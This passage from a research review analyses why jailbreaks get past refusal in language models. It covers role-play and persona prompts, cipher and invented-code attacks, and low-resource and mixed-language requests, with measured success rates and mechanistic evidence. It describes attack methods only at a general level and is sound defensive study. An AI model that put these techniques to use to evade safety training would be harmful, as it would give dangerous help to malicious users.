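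Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, giving 10,800 attempts, and trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. On Gemma 7B, a linear probe was right 93% of the time for attack methods seen in training, but averaged only 64% on held-out methods. A nonlinear probe fell from 87% to 59%. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the test examples were successes. In an expanded version by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, which covers five models, average accuracy on unseen methods was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than chance. Probes did better on unseen methods only for a Mistral model, which they describe as not safety-trained.

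They conclude that different attacks exploit different features. That may be right, but the probes could also transfer poorly because they learned a shortcut. On Gemma, only nine of the 35 methods succeeded more than 10% of the time, and prompts made with the same method had similar activations. A probe could do well by learning to identify each method and whether it tends to work, which wouldn't help with a new method. The probes must have learned more than this, because changing the model's activations to raise or lower a probe's prediction also changed the model's behavior. With the nonlinear probe, raising the prediction increased the success rate on Gemma from 17% to 74%, and lowering it reduced the rate to 6%.

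Kumar and Ahuja try to explain one jailbreak at a time, without using averages. They start with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. They use a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then estimate which feature, at which token, would do most to bring back the refusal if it were reset to its value in the plain request. They reset that feature, recalculate, and repeat. On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average, whereas earlier methods often failed after 20. They counted a refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matched that of the original refusal, which is a rough test.

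In one example, a prompt told Llama that it was running in a special developer mode and asked how to obtain firearms illegally. Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. This roughly fits the interference account, in which the jailbreak adds an innocent concept and reduces the harm signal. But the result would look the same if the model had learned that talk of developer modes usually accompanies harmless programming questions. In an earlier layer, the last of five changes produced a refusal even though it strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misread that feature. There may also be several ways to restore refusal, so a small set of features that can be changed to restore it need not be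 the set that the jailbreak disrupted.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore strongest for the model's state just before it replies. Many jailbreaks leave the model in a similar state at that point, with refusal weak, and reversing part of that state usually stops them. The rewriting attack in *HARC* may be an exception. Attacks seem to reach that state in different ways, with persona prompts leaving the harm signal in place and disguised requests apparently weakening it, though the readings for disguised requests are the least reliable. None of these experiments measured whether the concepts an attack adds overlap with the harmfulness or refusal direction, or how often those concepts appear with the harmful topic in pretraining. A weakened harm signal therefore fits the interference account but does not favor it over the coverage account.

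## Why can role-play get past refusal?

Role-play attacks come in at least three types. Some assign the model a character, such as a propagandist. Others set the request inside a story or a game. A third type claims a professional purpose, such as that the user is a researcher or that the model is an analyst writing a security report. Role-play usually leaves the request in plain language, so the model is unlikely to have misunderstood the words.

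### Is role-play an unusual combination?

Role-play about dangerous topics is probably not unusual in pretraining data, given how much crime fiction there is. This is even clearer for professional framings, since threat reports and security manuals are written to discuss attacks.

This argument isn't based on an actual count, and it depends on which pairing one counts. A novelist can have a villain build a bomb without explaining how, so fiction may often mention dangerous topics but rarely contain working instructions. If the pairing that matters is fiction with usable instructions, the ratio could be low after all. But the model has to refuse or comply based on the prompt alone, which contains the story and the topic but not the instructions.

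Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls whether the model behaves badly after harmful training. The feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned how such characters talk, which would be surprising if they were rare in that text.

The combination is more likely to be rare in safety training, which could contain many plain harmful requests and much harmless role-play but few refusals in the middle of a story. If so, the coverage account explains the failure. Dangerous role-play may also be rare in an assistant's everyday conversations, but perhaps only because few users ask for anything dangerous. The ratio would then be close to 1, so the pairing would not be atypical.

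### Inferring which character is speaking

The persona selection model (Marks et al., 2026) can explain role-play jailbreaks without appealing to rare combinations of concepts. In pretraining, a network learns to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it has to keep track of what each wants and knows. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and the model normally replies as that character.

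On this theory, a network treats text as evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

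A role-play prompt should work in a similar way, by making another character more likely to be the one who replies. The chance of compliance is then an average over the possible characters:

P(comply) = Σ P(comply | character) × P(character | prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two candidates: the Assistant, which complies with 1% of harmful requests, and a villain, who complies with 90%. Before any role-play, the Assistant is 1,000 times as probable as the villain. The prompt contains three independent cues, each ten times as likely to come before the villain's words as before the Assistant's. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the villain's odds by ten. The model complies 1.9% of the time with one cue, 9.1% with two, and 45.5% with three. Cues that do almost nothing alone can be effective together, even if they often occur with each other and with the topic.

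However, models don't take on every character completely. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that leading models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, especially villains who are deceitful or manipulative, and attributes this to safety training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a set of instructions for making a biological weapon, without the usual chat formatting. The model always changed the subject, even though the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking and the most likely continuation was another instruction. Safety training therefore seems to block some content no matter who is speaking, which the simplest version of the theory would not predict.

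### Why meaningless strings might be different

Marks and colleagues do not extend this explanation to the near-gibberish strings that automated search finds. They doubt that a network would treat such a string as evidence that the Assistant has become more willing to comply. They think the string exploits a bug that makes the network portray the Assistant badly, just as a character might behave oddly because the story's author was drunk. The bug only has to affect the first few words of the reply, because the search selects strings that make the reply open with agreement, and compliance is then the most likely continuation, as in prefix injection.

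The forum commenter who proposed crosstalk between concepts also questioned this part of the essay. Perhaps the string causes the author to change the character, so that the network now represents the Assistant as eager to please. This is possible because text that is meaningless to people may still carry information for a network, as the invisible alterations did in the mislabelled-image experiment. Researchers could test this by following the string with harmless questions on other subjects. A changed character should affect those answers too, whereas a bug that affects only the opening of one reply should not.

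### Predictions that differ

Ordinary role-play raises a similar question. The model may have adopted a character who would comply, or an unfamiliar mixture may have disrupted its reading of harm. The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Adopted character | Disrupted reading of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective characters | Those who would willingly comply | Those who rarely appear with the topic |
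| Harm signal at the request | Can stay strong | Should weaken |
| Answers to harmless questions | Change to suit the character | Change little |
| Moving activations back toward the Assistant | Should reduce harmful answers | Should help only if it also restores the harm signal |

### Experiments with persona prompts

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to invent characters who would comply with a given instruction and to write prompts telling a model to play them. The prompts covered 43 categories of harm, and each model gave 45 replies per category. With these prompts, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B. The true rates were probably higher, because the automated judge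 missed about a third of the harmful replies.

In many of these cases, the question was harmless by itself and gave the model no reason to refuse, so they were not strictly jailbreaks. One question was how someone might spread their perspective widely, and the harm came from the persona, an aggressive propagandist. The success rate averaged 96% for xenophobia and 81% for sexism, where voicing the character's opinions is itself the harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models adopt characters, but weaker evidence about why they stop refusing.

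In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the adopted character in models' activations. They recorded the activations of three open models answering questions as the default Assistant and in 275 other roles, then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the Assistant. The resulting direction measures how Assistant-like a model's current character is. Prompts from the 2023 persona dataset produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone.

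Pushing the activations toward the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. The models usually still answered the question, but harmlessly. A milder version intervened only when the activations fell below a typical Assistant level. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering their scores on ability tests. Both results fit the explanation that role-play works by getting the model to adopt another character, though the Assistant direction may also represent a general tendency to be harmless.

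In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned a role, asked an unrelated question, and then asked something harmful. Models further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant. Demons presumably appear with evil deeds more often than angels do, so if rare pairings caused the failure, "angel" should have worked better as a jailbreak. However, this is only one pair of roles, and the researchers did not count how often either appears with the topics they asked about.

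A persona can also reduce refusals without producing much more harm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used an automated search to merge and rewrite descriptions of fictional characters, keeping those that led to the fewest refusals. On one set of requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. The model mostly deflected the requests without openly refusing. This would be expected if it still detected the harm and had only stopped declining in the Assistant's usual way. However, the search selected characters for reducing refusals, not for helping with the requests.

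### Do the parts work only together?

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the closest test of the combination account. They split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions, then tried every combination of these parts without changing the request. The prompts gave the model professional roles in settings such as military intelligence and historical research. The table averages the results across three small open models, four prompts and 457 harmful requests.

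| Parts added to the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The parts reinforce one another. Their individual success rates add up to 63.4%, so trying each part separately would have succeeded on at most 63.4% of requests, even if no two parts worked on the same request. The full prompt succeeded on 80.2%, so at least 16.8% of requests got harmful help from the full prompt but not from any single part.

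That figure depends on uncertain labels. In a larger version with a fourth model, the automated judge marked about 16% of the replies as uncertain, most of which it had counted as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that errors in the least favorable direction could remove the extra effect of combining the scenario with the instructions, but not the separate effects of adding either one to the other.

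If the labels are roughly right, the results fit half of the combination account, since the models handled each part fairly well alone. They don't show that the models failed because the combination was rare. A professional persona, a matching scenario and instructions for a report fit together naturally, and a question about an attack is normal in security work. The full prompt may well be more typical of pretraining text than any part alone. The invented example with three cues produces the same pattern simply because the effects of the cues add up.

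A proper test would keep the format fixed and vary how well the character fits the topic. If role-play works by combining concepts that models rarely see together, a question about hacking should get past refusal more often with a pastry chef as the character than with a security analyst, provided that both characters are equally common and equally likely to help.

In *Persona Attack*, Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) added instructions to a model's conversation memory step by step. They too found that success depended on which instructions they combined, with success rates reaching 95% in some configurations. This result also leaves open whether the combinations worked because they were rare.

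### Role-play on recent models

Well-known role-play templates now rarely work on the strongest models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Together, fixed templates for disguising requests, including role-play and ciphers, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The rate for role-play alone could differ.

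Prompts that another model wrote for each request succeeded more often. One-shot persuasion, which includes role-play, hypothetical questions and appeals to authority, succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on topics where the prompt could give a plausible purpose, such as researching coercion or writing a violent scene for a novel.

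Smaller studies found similar results. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two of five conversations, both times on the first message, after the attacker presented the request as graduate research or network testing. The academic framing also worked once on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SHAPE* (2026) found role-play generally more effective than ciphers on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, but its tests concern educational models, so the ranking may not hold for dangerous requests.

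The adopted-character explanation is less convincing when the user is the one claiming a professional role. The model can remain the Assistant and help because the user appears to have a good reason. Sometimes the user does have one, since researchers and security testers ask such questions. When the reason is false, the failure is closer to being deceived about the user's purpose than to taking on a new personality.

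### Which explanation fits better?

When a prompt assigns the model a character, the evidence favors the explanation that the model adopts the character over the explanation that role-play disrupts its recognition of harm. Harmful characters work better than harmless ones that are just as far from the Assistant, personas change the answers to harmless questions, and moving the activations back toward the Assistant reduces the harm. The model's internal signal that a request is harmful also seems to remain, as the persona attack in *HARC* suggested. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how strongly activations distinguished harmful requests from matched harmless ones. In one set of requests where role-play had removed the refusal, the distinction at the request kept 75% to 80% of its strength along the original direction. At the start of the reply, it kept only 9% to 14%, compared with 26% to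 30% when the model still refused.

Part of that contrast is unavoidable. A model processes text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request. The signal may also partly reflect harmful wording, which role-play leaves in place.

These experiments also have not isolated the step at which the model adopts a new character. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analyzing it, but they could not confirm this because swapping outputs between two differently worded instructions to analyze also changed compliance.

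Interference could still weaken refusal after the model has detected the harm. Competing objectives could too, because training a model to stay in character favors playing the villain. But none of these experiments shows that role-play works only when the character and the topic rarely appear together, so role-play so far gives little support to the claim that rarity causes refusal to fail.

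## Why can encoded text get past refusal?

To refuse an encoded request because of its meaning, a model must recognize that the text is encoded, recover the meaning, and apply its refusal training to that meaning.

The attack does not work if the model fails at either of the first two steps. A model that does not recognize the code may treat the text as noise, so attackers usually tell the model that the text is encoded. A model that recognizes the code but cannot read it tends to produce gibberish or a generic reply.

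A jailbreak requires a failure at the third step, where the model understands the request well enough to answer but does not refuse. The model may fail to refuse because it never writes the request out in the plain words that would normally trigger a refusal. Wei and colleagues found that their encoding attack was strongest when the model also had to encode its answer. They infer that readable words at the start of an answer help a model refuse.

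If a model that cannot decode gives no useful answer, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(decode) × P(comply | decode)

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that refusal weakens as the code gets harder.

| Code | Model decodes it | Model complies after decoding | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Hard | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The moderate code works best. If a stronger model decoded the hard code 80% of the time and its refusals were equally weak, attacks using the hard code would succeed 72% of the time.

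### CipherChat

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind, called CipherChat. They assigned the model the role of a code expert, explained the code, and showed it three harmful questions with answers, all written in the code. In three classical codes, GPT-4 gave natural, relevant replies 24%, 86% and 94% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave none. Both models could use a standard numeric code for characters. In that code, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to questions about crime 68.3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

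The attack relied on harmful examples as well as the code. Replacing them with harmless ones cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers with the numeric code from 68.3% to 2.0%. Harmful examples in plain English, without the instructions about codes, produced unsafe answers only 1.0% of the time. With two classical codes, harmless examples still produced rates of 25.6% and 39.7%, so those codes depended less on harmful examples.

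One version of CipherChat described the conversation to GPT-4 as coded but used only plain English, and 70.9% of the answers were unsafe. When the prompt mentioned English instead of a code, the rate fell to 1.0%. Some of CipherChat's success may therefore have come from the pretense of a secret conversation, which is closer to role-play than to encoding.

These results are out of date. In the 2026 benchmark by Maple and colleagues, encoding attacks produced only slightly more unsafe replies than plain requests did.

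### Codes invented for the attack

Yuan and colleagues also tried made-up alphabets, but these failed even with more than ten examples. They concluded that letter-level codes work only if they appeared in the model's pretraining data. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) showed that stronger models do not have this limit. They generated random substitution codes, taught each one to the model within the prompt, and then sent the harmful request in that code. Human reviewers checked the apparent successes and kept only answers that were specific and factually correct.

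| Model | Random codes | Any of eleven existing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% |

The comparison favors the random codes because a request counted as a success if any of at least 20 codes worked. The success rate from trying many codes was more than double that of a single attempt.

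The researchers made codes harder by changing more of the alphabet. In the two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, jailbreak success rose with difficulty, then fell to zero, because easy codes mostly led to refusals and the hardest ones led to incoherent or unhelpful text. As a separate check, they gave the models ordinary exam questions in the same codes, and accuracy fell steadily as the codes got harder.

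Within the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, more capable models got higher exam scores and gave more harmful answers when each model was tested with its best code. That result comes from 35 requests, and the trend is less clear in the table, where GPT-4o-mini was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o. Gemini models didn't show the rise and fall. Attacks on them kept improving as the codes got easier, as would happen if decoding were the only obstacle.

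Huang and colleagues explain their results by "computational overload". They argue that a model has to translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once, and that a hard code leaves too little capacity for the judgment. They contrast this with mismatched generalization, in which safety training didn't cover some inputs that the model can handle. But their main result fits both explanations. A code that changes only a few letters still looks like English, so refusal training on English may still work. Changing more letters makes the text both harder to decode and less like the safety data.

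An experiment could separate the two explanations by leaving the harmful request in plain English and making the model do an equally demanding translation of something else. Refusal should still weaken if the cause is overload, but not if the cause is poor coverage of encoded requests.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that overload doesn't fully explain the attack's success. They added a second model to check the conversation for harm. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked another copy of itself, it lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10 percentage points, from 73.8%. The checker did not have to write an encoded answer, yet it still missed most of the harm. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks as a checker, but it also blocked 96% of harmless requests in the same code.

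### Decoding and refusal measured separately

An attack success rate depends on both whether a model can decode the text and whether it is willing to comply. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measured decoding alone by asking five models to decode texts without acting on them. With one letter cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts but only 64% of harmful instructions. Averaged over four easier codes, the figures were 71% and 46% for Claude and 48% and 42% for GPT-4o. No model could decode strong modern encryption.

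If refusal explains the gap, Claude sometimes recognized harm in encoded text, so the third step does not always fail. Claude would also have refused a fairly harmless task, since someone who encoded a harmful question learns nothing from seeing it decoded. But the researchers inferred refusal from lower decoding scores, and the harmless texts differed from the harmful ones in style and subject, which could explain some of the gap.

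Maskey and colleagues added a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising text is to a language model. For one cipher, the filter reduced the share of harmless texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly from 90% to 10%, and the share of harmful instructions from 76% to 6%. The filter responded to the cipher regardless of the message's content. It had almost no effect on another code that GPT-4o could read just as well.

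Models can make the same mistake without a filter. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each request in plain text, then in plain text with a sentence announcing a code, and finally in encoded form with the same sentence. The encoding swapped letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests first, then harmless ones.

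| Model | Plain text | Announcement only | Announcement and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

Llama refused almost all the harmful requests in this code, but it refused the harmless ones just as often, so its refusals don't show that it resists the code. The announcement alone caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the effect came from the changed letters. The models could usually decode the text, and in most cases they decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, so poor decoding does not explain the pattern.

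The automated judge also counted replies as refusals if they only repeated the request or were irrelevant. When two other models rechecked a sample, they put 49% and 63% of the judged refusals in those categories. For this code, leaving out the replies that repeated the request hardly changed the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests, but irrelevant replies could still have inflated both rates.

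A second code, which used stylized versions of ordinary letters, had a different effect. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests written in it and Tülu only 44%, far below their plain-text rates. Llama also refused 41% of harmless requests in this code, while Tülu refused 6%. Whether a code makes a model refuse too much or too little therefore depends on both the code and the model.

### Does encoding damage capability?

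Even when a model complies with an encoded request, having to decode it might make the answer worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measures this loss in five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

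On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. On graduate-level science questions, average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1% for Haiku and from 92.4% to 87.3% for Opus. Much of the difference came from decoding, because a more capable model, Opus 4.5, could read several ciphers that Haiku could not.

The loss in performance may be larger in longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training used tools to carry out biology research tasks. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, lowered its score by 40% on average. The model often reverted to plain text, so the test did not measure the loss from staying in code throughout.

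More surprising prompts did not cause bigger losses, so strangeness alone does not seem to damage a model. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the correlation between perplexity and loss was −0.25, which is not statistically significant, and it was 0.13 after the researchers controlled for length. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted loss much better, with a correlation of 0.69. Some of the longest codes repeat a few symbols, so each token is easy to predict even though the whole message takes a lot of work to read.

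The study tested only 28 jailbreaks, so it could have missed a modest effect of perplexity. The link with length supports part of the overload explanation, since longer codes seem to leave the model less capacity for the question. But it doesn't show that they leave less capacity for refusal, because the questions were harmless and the researchers did not compare how much each jailbreak worsened the model's answers with how well it overcame refusals.

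### Which account fits?

The coverage account fits encoding attacks best. It needs a small change for random codes, because they are absent from both pretraining and safety training. In that case, pretraining gives the model a general ability to learn a code from examples.

The same attack is a problem for the combination account. A code invented for one prompt has never appeared with any topic, dangerous or not. Its expected and observed co-occurrences with the dangerous topic are therefore both zero, and the ratio that defines an atypical combination is undefined. Even with an established code, the combination may be rare only because the code is rare.

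Attacks that use mathematical notation provide a rough test of whether an unusual combination is enough to get past refusal. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), some attacks added mathematical formatting to a harmful request but left its words mostly readable. In others, a second model rewrote the whole request as a mathematical problem. On the four models that received both kinds, the average success rate was 8.0% for plain requests, 11.0% with the formatting and 56.2% with the rewriting. Harmful requests in mathematical formatting must be very rare, yet the formatting barely helped. The rewriting seems to have worked because it hid the request's usual wording, although the two kinds of attack also came with different instructions.

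Evidence from inside the models is also compatible with the coverage account. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that a probe for harmful content detected little harm in unfamiliar ciphers when it was trained only on plain text. It improved on unfamiliar ciphers with each family of ciphers added to its training. Safety training might generalize the same way, though unlike a probe, it changes how the model responds.

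Zhang, Xu and colleagues likewise used plain requests to find a harm direction in their four models. It ranked a harmful encoded request above a harmless one 62% to 81% of the time (chance is 50%). In every model, it did worse on encoded text than on plain text. The harm signal may therefore be weaker in encoded text, but the researchers do not consider the question settled. As with other disguised requests, a weaker signal would not by itself favor the interference account.

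Refusal can probably extend beyond the formats in the safety data, which a strict version of the coverage account rules out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through three stages of post-training. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in the lookalike code. The gains were similar, but the difference in the code remained about 35 points smaller than in plain text.

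### The missing control

To test whether rare combinations matter, researchers need two codes that are equally common in pretraining but differ in how often they appear with dangerous topics. The codes should also add similar numbers of tokens. Researchers should send harmful and harmless requests on matching themes in both codes, and check that the model decodes all four groups equally well. They should also send the requests in plain text, with and without saying that a code is being used.

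Most studies don't even include harmless requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and found only one that reported how often models wrongly flagged harmless requests in the same form. Their own experiment covers most of the comparison, including the announcement and the measurements of decoding. It does not match the codes by how often they occur in pretraining, which is hard to do when a model's training data is private.

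Researchers could get around this by inventing two codes and further pretraining a small open model on equal amounts of text in each, with dangerous topics appearing in only one. They would then give the model safety training in plain English alone. If the model could read both codes equally well, the combination account, unlike the coverage account, would predict more harmful answers in the code that had never appeared with dangerous topics. It would also predict no matching difference in how the model treats harmless requests.

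## Why can rare and mixed languages get past refusal?

A model has to work out what a request in an unfamiliar language means before it can refuse, as it does with a cipher. But unlike an invented cipher, a real language has everyday text written in it, so the model has usually learned something about it in pretraining. Language attacks take four forms, and only some of them combine things that rarely occur together.

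The simplest attack of this kind writes the whole request in a language with little training data. Researchers usually call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Zulu's share is about 0.001%. Zulu text about weapons is scarce mainly because all Zulu text is scarce, so this attack uses a rare language but not necessarily an unusual combination of language and topic.

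Code-switching means changing languages within a conversation or a sentence. *Code Mixologist* (2026) describes it as ubiquitous in multilingual communities. Many people mix Hindi with English every day, but hardly anyone mixes eight languages in one sentence.

Transliteration, which writes a language in another language's script, varies in the same way. People often type Hindi in Latin letters. French in Cyrillic letters is clearly an atypical combination, since both are common but almost never appear together. The last form uses the slightly odd phrasing that machine translation produces. The web contains plenty of machine-translated text, so this phrasing is probably not rare in pretraining data.

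### From GPT-4 to current models

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), native speakers translated 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English versions. In low-resource languages, the rates were 14.9% for ChatGPT and 10.2% for GPT-4, about three times as high as in high-resource languages other than English. An attacker who tried every language would have gotten ChatGPT to answer 44.8% of the requests unsafely, and GPT-4 27.3%.

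In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate, then labeled GPT-4's replies by hand. For 79% of the requests, at least one of four low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusal. The last column below leaves out unclear replies, in which GPT-4 often produced nonsense, misread the request or just translated it.

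| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, among clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

GPT-4 almost never refused requests in Hmong. Hmong looks like a weaker attack than Zulu because GPT-4 mostly failed to give a relevant answer. GPT-4 gave just as many unclear replies in Guarani, but more than half of its clear replies were refusals. So a model's ability in a language does not fully determine how often it refuses in that language. Yong and colleagues blame safety training that focused on English, but acknowledge that they could not test this because GPT-4's training is secret.

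In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) tested requests that mix languages. They had GPT-4o merge the ten language versions of each of Deng and colleagues' requests into a single query, which contained 7.8 languages on average. They report 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, but the average success rate across the six models in their main comparison more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% with the mixed queries.

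Plain translation has since become much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tried 47 requests in four African languages on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023. That figure must come from a separate test in which Deng and colleagues added a role-play jailbreak to the translated request, because translation alone averaged only 14.9% across their three low-resource languages on the same model.

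Marx and Dunaiski also translated 55 longer conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks in English. These succeeded 72.7% of the time in English, 62.3% in Swahili and 49.1% in Zulu, so these attacks were weaker in the rarer languages. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the Zulu rate rose to 61.7%. The researchers credit better translation, but the English rate also rose, to 88.1%, with no translation to correct. Much of the gain therefore probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

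Some recent models refuse harmful requests in almost any language, at least when the languages are common. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, mixed English, Chinese and Spanish in nine ways, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests in each mix. Small open models are still very bad at refusing harmful requests in low-resource languages, and researchers can examine their internals to see why.

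### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that models probably use a shared mechanism to refuse in different languages, rather than a separate one for each. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction from the activations in several of them. Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction did the same, with compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

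If the languages share a refusal direction, something must keep requests in Yoruba from activating it. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a request's average distance from its own group, a, with its average distance from the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with, followed by the silhouette score.

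| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a higher score than German, even though both models refuse reliably in German and rarely in Yoruba. So separation measured this way cannot be the main reason those two models fail to refuse in Yoruba.

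Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and used a larger Qwen model. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The silhouette scores fit the explanation better in this study, at 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and less than 0.1 for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba.

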